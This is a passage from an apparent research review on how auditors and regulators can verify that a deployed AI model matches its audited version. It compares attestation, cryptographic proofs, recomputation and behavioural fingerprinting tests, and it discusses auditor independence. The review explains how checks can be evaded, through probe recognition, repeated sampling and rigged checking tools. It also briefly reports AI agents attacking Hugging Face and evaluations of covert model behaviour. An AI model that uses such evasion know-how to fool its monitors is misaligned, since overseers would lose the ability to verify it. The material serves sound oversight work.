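*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies this order within a single answer, proving randomly chosen layers of the model instead of all of them. The largest test was a single run on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Its main experiments calculated the sample from the provider's own sealed data rather than using a beacon, a public source of random numbers outside the provider's control. This requires no third party, but a provider that can prepare its data repeatedly has many chances at a lucky sample. In the example above, a 5% chance of escaping detection rises to 99% after 100 attempts.

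More samples can compensate. Song assumes a provider that makes up to 2^64 attempts and wants its total chance of success to stay below 2^−40. If half of the computation is wrong, the probability that 105 samples all miss the errors is 2^−105. Multiplying by 2^64 attempts gives 2^−41, just under the limit. Drawing the sample from an outside source would require far fewer checks.

False alarms limit what sampling can show when each check is statistical. If 1% of answers come from another model, 300 checks should find about three of them. But a test that wrongly rejects 1% of honest answers would also raise about three alarms in 300 checks even if every answer were honest. TOPLOC's lack of false alarms is therefore encouraging, but it comes from its own tests. A cryptographic proof avoids the problem if the provider serves the integer model.

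Random checks, like random audit tests, will almost certainly miss a change that affects only one answer in a million. Attestation is stronger here because every connection can include it with almost no overhead.

### Which method could work for closed frontier models

| | TEE attestation | Zero-knowledge proof | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying party trusts, besides the holder | The chip maker, the verification service and whoever reviewed the code | The mathematics and the proof software | The outsider with the weights |
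| Extra computing | Below 7% for most requests on Hopper processors | Roughly 40 to 95 times the original work for each proven answer | Less than the original work for each checked answer |
| Secrecy of the weights | Protected while the TEE holds | Protected in FlashProve, not in Sable | The outsider needs a copy |
| Coverage of the configuration | Everything in the measured software and files | Integer weights, the prompt and, in some systems, random choices | Whatever the provider hands over |
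| State in late 2026 | Commercial services exist | Research prototypes | Tested tools that need privileged access |

Attestation is the method closest to practical use. It adds little overhead, covers the system prompt and serving software as well as the weights, and leaves the weights with the developer. Shiina and colleagues mention Microsoft's service and similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic, but these projects mainly aim to keep users' prompts secret from the provider rather than to show outsiders that the running model matches the audited one. The same hardware can do both, but a developer would have to accept reference values from someone else.

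Proofs offer the strongest guarantee if the developer doesn't trust the auditor with its weights and the public doesn't trust the chip maker, but they aren't ready for a frontier service. FlashProve is limited to 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain. Ticong notes that Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact, and UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy it. The proof software also needs scrutiny. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve's team used a formal verification tool to prove the protocol secure but doesn't guarantee that the paper, the formal version and the running code all agree.

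Recomputation needs no new hardware and can work with the ordinary floating-point model, so it could start soonest wherever an auditor already has the weights. The obstacle is getting access to them.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI models in use, including methods of verification, and found that 15 already had a commercial technical basis. But he concludes that they are ready only where the company running the model cooperates, and that none is adequate against a highly capable state. The ratings are largely his own judgement, though a second rater checked seven of the 20.

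Two methods together would be considerably stronger than either alone for a developer that cooperates but has a reason to hide a particular change. The developer could attest to every connection against the auditor's reference values, while the auditor recomputes a few hundred randomly chosen answers each day. To keep the weights secret, the auditor could recompute them inside a TEE from a different chip maker, on machines outside the developer's control. A developer that had broken the protection on its own servers would still have to produce answers that matched the recorded model.

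## Behavioural fingerprints taken from outside

Anyone with an ordinary account can save a deployed model's answers, send the same prompts later and test whether the answers have changed. They don't need the developer's consent or knowledge, so they can do this even if the developer refuses to attest to its service, prove its answers or share its weights. But the outsider sees only text, which varies even when the model stays the same, so the check depends on statistics and on where the saved answers came from.

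### A test from start to finish

If answers are one word long, a verifier can count how often each one comes back. Longer answers almost never repeat exactly, so the verifier has to measure how similar they are. Gao and colleagues designed Model Equality Testing for this purpose:

1. The verifier chooses a fixed set of prompts. The main experiments used 25 passages from Wikipedia in five languages, which the model had to continue.
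2. It sends each prompt to the reference model about 10 times and stores the answers, cut off at 50 tokens. These are the baseline.
3. It collects the same number of answers from the service under test, with the same settings.
4. It calculates a distance between the two sets of answers.
5. It works out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.
6. If this probability is below a level chosen in advance, such as 1%, it reports a difference.

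The distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let *k* be the number of positions at which two answers have the same token, let *x* and *x*′ be two baseline answers to the same prompt, and let *y* and *y*′ be two current answers to it. Then

MMD = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

If both sets of answers came from the same model, old answers resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, so the terms cancel, apart from sampling noise.

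Suppose a model once answered a one-word question with "red" or "blue" equally often, and now answers "red" 80% of the time. Two old answers match with probability 0.5, two new answers with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and an old and a new answer with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18.

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce such a large distance. The verifier mixes the old and new answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the distance, repeating this, say, 1,000 times. If only four of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.004, and a verifier working at the 1% level reports a change.

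At the 5% significance level, the test detected a median of 77.4% of the alterations that Gao and colleagues tried, such as storing the weights at lower precision. The measure compares answers one position at a time, so two different models could in principle have a distance of zero.

An experiment by Gao and colleagues is encouraging for anyone monitoring a developer's own updates. They trained a small Llama model further on computer code, and a test using the Wikipedia prompts detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps. Retraining for one purpose evidently changes other behaviour too, so the prompts don't always have to target the behaviour that changed. But the test was weaker when it had to compare characters instead of tokens, as it must with most commercial services. It then detected another company's model every time, but an 8-bit version of the original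 model only 7% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate.

The survey of 31 Llama endpoints in summer 2024 found that 11 deviated from Meta's weights. Those results are out of date, because hosts have since changed their software and models many times, but the survey showed that outside testing was affordable, at less than a dollar per audit. Every endpoint at Perplexity failed, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of its three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The code and data are public, so anyone can repeat the analysis.

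### False alarms in daily monitoring

A verifier that tests an unchanged model every day at the 1% significance level should expect 365 × 0.01 = 3.65 false alarms a year. The chance of a year with no false alarms is 0.99^365, or about 2.6%. A developer facing a false accusation about every three months will soon stop taking the verifier's accusations seriously.

The verifier could divide the 1% by 365 and raise the alarm only when the day's p-value falls below about 0.00003. This keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year to 1%, but it ignores evidence that builds up over many days. A small change that produced a p-value of 0.001 every day for a month would never trigger the alarm, although 30 such results in a row could hardly be chance.

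Sequential tests accumulate the evidence instead. One type works like a series of bets against "no change". The verifier starts with an imaginary dollar and stakes everything it has each day, at odds that would be fair if the model were unchanged. The factor by which a day's bet multiplies the stake is called an e-value. A standard way to calculate it from the day's p-value is

*e* = 1/(2√*p*)

The verifier raises the alarm when the stake reaches $100. If nothing has changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, so three in a row raise it from $1 to $125. The change that gave a p-value of 0.001 every day would trigger the alarm on the second day.

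An ordinary day with a p-value of 0.5 cuts the stake by 29%, so after months without a change almost nothing would be left to bet. The verifier can avoid this by dividing the dollar among bets that start on different days. Each bet must also be fair given the earlier results. Reusing the same baseline answers for every comparison breaks this condition, because a baseline that is unrepresentative by chance distorts every comparison in the same direction. A large baseline reduces this problem, and using a new part of the baseline for each comparison removes it.

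Leshin and colleagues use e-values in Stability Monitor, the system that compares new fingerprints with old ones every few hours. It converts each answer into a list of numbers and calculates the energy distance, a close relative of the MMD. In controlled tests, they changed the model family, the version, the serving software, the numerical precision or the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The system caught every change at the next hourly fingerprint except a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. That change took 18 fingerprints to detect, and a test that treated each hour separately might never have found it.

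After each alarm, Stability Monitor adopts the latest fingerprint as its new baseline. This suits a customer who wants one alert per change. A verifier checking a model against an audit should also keep the original baseline. Otherwise the system will report that the service is stable when it has only been stable since the last change.

### Where the reference answers come from

Stability Monitor compares an endpoint with its own past behaviour, while Gao and colleagues compared endpoints with weights that Meta had published. The calculations are similar, but a match in the first case suggests that the endpoint hasn't changed, while a match in the second suggests that it is running the published weights. Three designs from 2026 take their baselines from other sources.

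Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, also rely on public weights, which the verifier runs on its own machines. They look for hosts that send only some requests to a cheaper model. This is difficult because honest hosts also differ from one another in temperature, hidden instructions and penalties for repetition. For every answer, the verifier calculates how surprising the text is to the claimed model:

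*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The verifier first finds the temperature at which the batch's scores centre on zero, which largely removes the effect of settings that shift every answer. The verifier then counts the answers that still score above 3, which the claimed model would rarely write, and compares the count with a limit calculated from 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

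With 200 requests, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An adapted version of Model Equality Testing, calibrated on the same range of honest configurations, detected none of these partial substitutions in the settings where Mei and colleagues compared the two tests. The results depend heavily on which configurations count as honest. When Mei and colleagues left out repetition penalties, the test flagged the developer's own endpoint for one model in 26.9% of audits.

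API-TAIL did worst on a substitution that resembles an unannounced change by a developer. The substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, running on the developer's own platform and giving long answers. API-TAIL detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the older release supplied a quarter of the answers.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. Nobody outside the developer has a closed model's weights, so the paper takes its reference from an official endpoint. The probes are questions about obscure numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. A model often gives the same answer to such a question every time, right or wrong, while other models give different answers.

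The verifier first repeats its questions to the reference model to measure how often the new answers contradict the earlier ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they did so on 1.3% of 224 probes. Because the method allows for chance, the test would flag a relay only once its answers contradicted the stored ones on about 7% of the probes.

Fang and colleagues' method caught all 155 substitutions that would have made commercial sense for a relay. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of unchanged models or in a later set of 28, but 44 tests are too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. The method flagged seven of 28 endpoints on six real relay platforms, and six of those seven sold Claude models. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67 once the reference answers had been collected.

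In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) propose a fingerprinting method for regulators, and two of them work at PEReN, a French state body. The regulator would keep a database of configurations it has tested, each with a fingerprint and its test results. When it examined a new service, it would look for a match and reuse the results instead of repeating the whole evaluation. To produce the fingerprint, the model has to write a random sequence using only two words. Language models do this badly, and how they fail depends on the weights, the system prompt and the settings.

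FLIPS identified the right configuration 77% of the time from 32 requests, choosing among 237 configurations of 25 open-weight models. For detecting changes, its results on unfamiliar configurations matter more, because a model that its developer has changed is usually a configuration the regulator has never seen. When Richardeau and colleagues made 10% of the configurations unfamiliar, FLIPS flagged only 41% of these as new, and 23% of all the configurations it flagged were actually new. At those rates, if 100 out of 1,000 services were unfamiliar, it would correctly flag 41 and wrongly flag about 137.

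| Design | Source of the reference | What a match supports | Who could have supplied the wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing and API-TAIL | Public weights | The service behaves like the published model | Hardly anyone, since others can download the same weights |
| Stability Monitor | An earlier sample from the same endpoint | The service behaves as it did before | Whoever ran the endpoint at the time |
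| KBF | The developer's endpoint or a chosen cloud host | The relay behaves like the official service | The developer or the cloud host |
| FLIPS | A regulator's database | The service resembles a tested configuration | Whoever gave the regulator access to that configuration |

For closed models, this leaves a gap that better statistics can't fill. Suppose two developers each pass an audit. One sells the audited model, while the other sells a cheaper version from the first day. An outsider samples both services that day and again a month later, and finds no change in either. Having never seen the audited model's answers, the outsider can't tell which developer is selling it. The first sample of a closed model therefore has to be taken on trust, unless an auditor collected it during the audit.

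KBF relies on the same trust. Fang and colleagues assume that the relay can't control the official endpoint, which is reasonable when the relay is a reseller. But if the developer is being monitored, the reference comes from the organisation under suspicion.

An outsider's sample from the first day is still worth having, because it limits what the developer can change later without anyone noticing. The outsider should enter a commitment to the sample in a transparency log on the day they collect it, so that the developer has a fair way to contest an accusation.

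### Why the developer must not recognise the probes

A monitored party that knows which questions it will be tested on can improve its answers to those questions alone. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) give an example from advertising in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find fraudulent advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent advertisements that came up. The regulators' searches then returned fewer of them, without Meta having to screen its advertisements systematically.

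The verifier can guard against this kind of tuning by using secret probes and replacing them regularly. An additional public set lets other researchers repeat the check and lets the developer examine a disputed result.

A service can recognise secret probes if they look like test questions, so Fang and colleagues had a cheap language model reword theirs. They also tried asking for names instead of numbers, removing the fill-in-the-blank format and sending the questions one at a time. All four variants still caught every substitution and raised no false alarms. FLIPS has less protection because it sends the same unusual request repeatedly. Richardeau and colleagues assume that the service doesn't try to detect or manipulate the test.

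Public weights make this problem much smaller. With API-TAIL, the verifier can calculate how unlikely the claimed model was to give any answer, so it can use new prompts every day. Mei and colleagues used real user conversations, programming tasks and mathematics problems. A verifier of a closed model can use only the answers it has stored. Fang and colleagues collect new answers from the official service, but these would describe the model as it is now, not as it was when the baseline was taken.

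*AuthPrint* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) describes a way to fingerprint image-generating models without probes. While certifying the model, an auditor collects many of its images and secretly picks some pixel positions. The auditor then trains a second model to predict the values of those pixels from the image. The predictions are accurate for images from the certified model and worse for images from other models. Later, any user can send the auditor an image and learn whether it passes. The provider can't prepare for specific probes, since any ordinary image might be checked, and only the auditor knows which pixels the second model predicts.

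In Yao and Juarez's experiments, the secret reduced the success rate of forged images from 100% to zero, even though the forger had full access to the certified model. The most demanding setup needed 512,000 images and about 240 hours of graphics processor time. They also assume that the provider uses the same model throughout certification, so AuthPrint still requires trust in the first sample. They did not test text, where an answer of a few words offers far less material for a fingerprint than an image with hundreds of thousands of pixels.

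### Why an auditor needs a second source

Regulators sometimes ask a company to set up a special interface for audits. An auditor that can query only this interface can't establish whether customers get the same answers, however many questions it asks. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* proves this for fairness audits and proposes comparing the interface with a second source that the company doesn't control or can't easily tailor to the auditor.

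The two sources don't have to match perfectly for an auditor to detect manipulation. In a simulation, a simple model predicted people's incomes and treated women unfairly. The company changed 32% of the model's unfavourable decisions about women on the audit interface, enough to pass the audit. The auditor compared the answers to 127 of its 750 queries with those from the interface that ordinary users saw, and detected the manipulation 70% of the time, even though it had to guess people's gender from their first names and was right 94.2% of the time.

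The auditor has to independently measure how much the sources normally disagree. The paper proves that a company that supplies this figure itself can make the manipulation look like ordinary noise. For the same reason, the developer of a language model shouldn't tell the auditor how much its servers normally vary.

For a hosted model, the second source could be ordinary customer accounts, or answers that users have agreed to share. The auditor can send the same prompts through the audit interface and the customer accounts, and apply the permutation test to the two sets of answers. This check needs no stored baseline, but an auditor that took one during the audit can also compare the customers' answers with it.

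A difference between the sources may come from an update the developer is partway through releasing rather than from deceit. The remedy also fails if the developer can tell which customer accounts belong to the auditor.

Godinot and colleagues published a different approach in August 2026, called an oblivious audit. It hides which questions count, and works as follows:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of questions.
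2. The provider answers all of them and commits to the answers.
3. The auditor looks up the answers to a smaller, randomly chosen set. A cryptographic method called private information retrieval prevents the provider from learning which answers the auditor has read.

In an ordinary fairness audit with 400 cases, split equally between two groups, two false answers can hide a difference of one percentage point. If the auditor instead draws its 400 cases secretly from 2,000, a provider that wants to be 95% sure of passing could need to falsify about 220 answers, according to the paper's formula. If the auditor already knows the true answers to five of the cases, and the provider has an 80% chance of failing to recognise each one, the auditor's chance of catching the provider rises from about 2% to 37%.

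The figure of 220 would be enough for the provider but isn't a proven minimum, so the real gain may be smaller. The same caution applies to the paper's results on three datasets, where the chance of detection often roughly doubled. All of these results concern yes-or-no decisions, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for a language model's long, partly random answers.

An oblivious audit needs the provider to take part, and it still needs a second source. The auditor can confirm that the model answering the 2,000 questions is the one customers use only by checking cases whose true answers it already has, for example from querying the public service. Hiding the auditor's selection doesn't show this.

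### Proof or only a warning

Researchers disagree about how much an outside test can prove. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared several methods and concluded that text-only tests are limited when a substitution is subtle or the provider adapts to the test. Programs trained to tell a model's answers from those of a lower-precision version were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware a more promising way to get proof. Fang and colleagues, whose own results are much better, still describe KBF as a screening method and say that explaining why a real endpoint deviates would require further independent evidence.

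The argument for treating a test as proof is that its error rate is known and repeating the test can make that rate very small. Suppose a service changes on one day in 200, and a daily test catches 90% of changes and raises a false alarm on 1% of unchanged days. After one alarm, the chance that the service has changed is only about 31%, because unchanged days are much more common. If the verifier immediately repeats the test with unused probes and gets a second alarm, the chance rises to about 98%, and a third alarm would make coincidence very unlikely.

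Repetition can therefore prove that the answers have changed, but not why, so it can't show that anyone broke a promise. The case for a broken promise is strongest with an open-weight model, because the verifier can test each legitimate explanation on its own copy and rule it out. Mei and colleagues do this for the configurations they know about, but an honest host might use a different one.

A clean result is much weaker evidence than an alarm. In API-TAIL's hardest case, the test detected the older release at most 7% of the time. Someone who thought that substitution had a 10% chance should still put it above 9% after a clean result. Newer methods have improved on those Cai and colleagues examined, but small changes remain hard to detect. API-TAIL almost never flagged hosts using 4-bit weights when the answers were short.

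For a closed model, a regulator should not accept a clean outside test as proof that the developer still serves the audited version, and it should not penalise the developer for an alarm alone. A repeated alarm justifies demanding better evidence. The verifier has the prompts and answers that raised the alarm, so an auditor with the audited weights can check whether the audited model could plausibly have produced those answers.

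## Choosing the holder: developer, cloud company, auditor, regulator or several together

An auditor can settle a disputed alarm only if someone has kept the audited model's weights, or enough of its answers, where the developer could not change them. The holder may have to keep them for years. It should be independent of the developer, skilled enough to record and compare models, and secure against theft. It also needs access to the model and some power to act when the comparison shows a mismatch.

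No existing kind of organisation has all five qualities. The table rates the candidates for the hardest case, in which a developer may have changed its own closed model. The ratings are judgements, and individual organisations will differ.

| Holder | Independence | Technical skill | Security against theft | Access to the model | Power to act on a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | Very high | High | Complete | Complete, but it would be acting against itself |
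| Cloud company | Low if it invests in the developer or sells its models | High | High | Good if it runs the model | Can stop serving the model, at a cost to itself |
| Outside auditor | Depends on who chooses and pays it | High at a few specialists | Often modest | Whatever the contract allows | Can publish, if the contract allows |
| Evaluator embedded at the developer | As for an outside auditor | High | High while the record stays on site | The best of any outsider | Can report, within agreed terms |
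| Regulator | High, apart from political pressure | Often limited | Varies | Whatever the law allows | The strongest |
| Several together | High if they don't depend on one another | Combined | Depends on how they divide the secrets | That of the best-placed member | That of the strongest member |

The best argument for choosing the developer as holder is security, but it applies only to the weights and not to a digest, which is useless to a thief. The developer already has the weights, so keeping them only there gives thieves no second place to attack, which is a good reason not to hand out copies.

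A cloud company that runs the developer's servers could measure the model's files as they load, which the developer's customers can't do, instead of asking the developer for a digest. Cloud companies also have experienced security staff, and Cloudflare already holds digests for WhatsApp. But Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so reporting a mismatch could damage their own investments and lose them one of their largest customers. A cloud company with no such ties would be a better holder, though it would have to get the record from an auditor because it wouldn't be running the model.

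A regulator doesn't depend on the developer for income, and it can outlast both the developer and the auditor. It can also have legal powers that no private holder has. But it is usually short of expertise, because people who can fingerprint a frontier model can earn far more elsewhere. A government office with copies of several companies' weights would also attract foreign spies, and some users would worry about what the government might do with the weights. These objections are much weaker if the regulator stores only digests.

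An outside auditor that ran the tests knows which model passed, so it can spot a false entry in a log. But the auditor may be a small organisation with modest security and an uncertain future. More seriously, it may depend too much on the developer to risk displeasing it.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The pledges followed a July attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts models. At the end of September, executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), it includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

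An evaluator on site can record the baseline without taking the weights out of the building, by watching the developer load the model, computing the digest and collecting answers to secret probes. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes a similar argument for assessments in general. It recommends that they be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear route for escalating concerns.

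By mid-October, Anthropic had agreed to give employee-level access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and had named Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. A security professional quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* welcomed the METR agreement but argued that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

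| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Time | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI pre-approves the employees it can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards good results | Not announced | Covers a single run |
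| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after training | Six weeks | Can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Not announced | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics say these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the teams' individual members. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety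 commitments.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also said evaluators could ask to speak to employees it hadn't approved in advance. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will at least know what it couldn't examine.

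Recording a baseline takes much less access than most of these assessments. An evaluator with the right files can compute a digest without reading thousands of internal messages or interpreting a model's motives. Confirming that the files are the right ones is harder, because the evaluator has to see how OpenAI moves a model from testing into public service and may need to ask the engineers who do it. But OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on training and internal use, and the tasks it has described do not include comparing the public service with an audited model.

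Apollo will leave after four months and Transluce after six weeks, while a model may stay in service for a year or more. An embedded evaluator is therefore better suited to witnessing the recording of the baseline than to holding it. Before leaving, the evaluator should deposit the record with an organisation that will still be there when someone needs it.

The contract should say explicitly that the evaluator may publish the digest and the result of every later comparison, since a developer has no commercial reason to keep a digest secret. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes an existing contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over publication in early October. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions,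 and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential material.

Evaluators also rely on employees to point out anything the evaluators have missed. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they say to evaluators.

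### When the audited company chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture may still evaluate honestly, but there is good evidence from another industry that such ties can ruin an audit.

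*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain highly polluting factories to hire a certified auditor, who measured emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

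Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. A proper audit of a textile factory cost around 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories. Duflo and colleagues randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four parts:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
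2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed best with these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

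About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories accounted for most of the reduction. These factories also had the most to fear, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts support one another. A factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor if there were no back-checks, and an auditor known for leniency would still attract more customers if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

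The same system could work for baselines. Developers would pay into a common fund, an outside body would assign the holders and verifiers, and a second organisation would repeat some of the comparisons. These repeat checks would be easier than in Gujarat because the digest of an unchanged file stays the same, while a factory's emissions can change between visits.

Random assignment would be harder for AI models because only a handful of organisations have the skills to examine a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. The pool could shrink further, as Reuters reports that negotiators have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets. Holding a digest doesn't require those skills, so universities and other bodies could join the pool for that task.

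Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. But false reports were common in Gujarat even though it already had certificates, rotation and penalties. Anyone who expects similar rules to be enough for AI auditors needs a reason to think they would work better here.

### An inspector who rigged the machines

Independence from the audited company doesn't guarantee honesty either. Ronald Harris worked for years as a technician at the Nevada Gaming Control Board, the state agency that inspects slot machines. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *slot cheater receives seven year prison term*, he secretly altered the laptop software that the board's agents used to check the machines, so that checking a machine installed a cheat on it. Accomplices played those machines and collected the jackpots.

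Harris later worked out how to predict the results of some electronic games without touching them. This led to his arrest after an accomplice won $100,000 at a casino in Atlantic City, outside the board's territory. A Nevada judge sentenced Harris to seven years in prison. Prosecutors identified at least $42,000 in illegal payouts but said nobody knew the full amount. The Las Vegas Sun's *slot cheat accomplice enters guilty plea* reports that the state also put Harris on its list of people banned from casinos.

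The board didn't work for the casinos, and a stricter rule about who paid it would not have stopped Harris. His scheme depended on a checking tool that could change the machines it was supposed to examine. A verifier's software should therefore be able to read a model's files but never write to them, and the developer should be able to inspect that software before running it. A second organisation should repeat some checks with its own software.

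The corrupt technician's case is a reason not to rely on one independent holder, especially for secret probes. A jackpot leaves a record of who won it, but an employee who sold a copy of the probes to a developer might leave no trace, and every later check would look normal. The case is not a reason to prefer the developer as holder, because a single case doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Depositing the record outside the manufacturer

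American voting systems are a working example of taking the baseline out of the manufacturer's control. The Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency, certifies voting systems after an accredited laboratory has tested them. Under the commission's certification manual, the laboratory compiles the program itself from the source code it has reviewed, with a representative of the manufacturer present, instead of accepting the manufacturer's finished program. The manual's term for this is "trusted build."

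The laboratory then deposits the source code, the finished program and the digests of their files in an archive chosen by the commission. The manufacturer must also provide tools for checking that a machine in use still has the certified software. An election official can compare the digests from a local machine with the deposited ones, even if the manufacturer doesn't want the machine checked.

An AI auditor could follow almost the same procedure. The auditor and a representative of the developer would both watch the recording session, and the auditor would then deposit the digest. With both present, the developer couldn't give the auditor a digest computed elsewhere, or later claim that the auditor had fingerprinted the wrong files.

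The system has two weaknesses that an AI version should avoid. First, manufacturers choose and pay the testing laboratories, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Second, if officials rely on the manufacturer's tool for the comparison, a faulty or rigged tool could report a match regardless of what the archive contains. The tool should come from someone else, or at least be simple enough for an outsider to rewrite.

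### Four levels of assurance

How independent the holder must be depends on what the relying party suspects. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to rely on the company's word. The costs are rough estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026.

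| Level | Length and access | What it adds to the comparison of audited and deployed models | Estimated cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly through an interface | Little, since auditors largely accept the company's statements | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents and staff interviews | Statistical signatures of the models | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
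| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to the weights | Continuous monitoring, and payment from a source other than the audited company | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams | Hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

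The statistical signatures at AAL-2 are behavioural fingerprints that auditors would use to confirm that the deployed model is the one they examined. But an AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them. A signature at this level could reveal that a team released the wrong version by mistake. It gives much less protection against a developer that wants to hide a change, however good the statistics are.

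Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies, but they make outside payment of auditors mandatory only at AAL-3. At AAL-2 they ask for weaker safeguards, such as published terms, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies, and auditors with several sources of income. There is no technical reason to wait until AAL-3 to introduce a common fund for paying auditors. Waiting makes sense for techniques that don't exist yet, but a common fund is an administrative task, and Gujarat managed one in 2009.

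Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out assessments of this kind and could gain from more demand for them. Their proposals would restrict auditors considerably, so they don't look simply self-interested, but the potential gain is still relevant when reading the cost estimates and timetable.

AAL-4 addresses something closer to the Harris problem. Several teams would work with no shared dependencies, so that no single corrupt person or compromised tool could affect them all. They would also attack the checking system to look for ways around it. Brundage and colleagues think this level might eventually be necessary for an agreement between the United States and China.

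### Copies for what must not change, split keys for what must stay secret

Dividing the holder's job among several organisations can make a baseline much safer, or much less safe, depending on what they hold.

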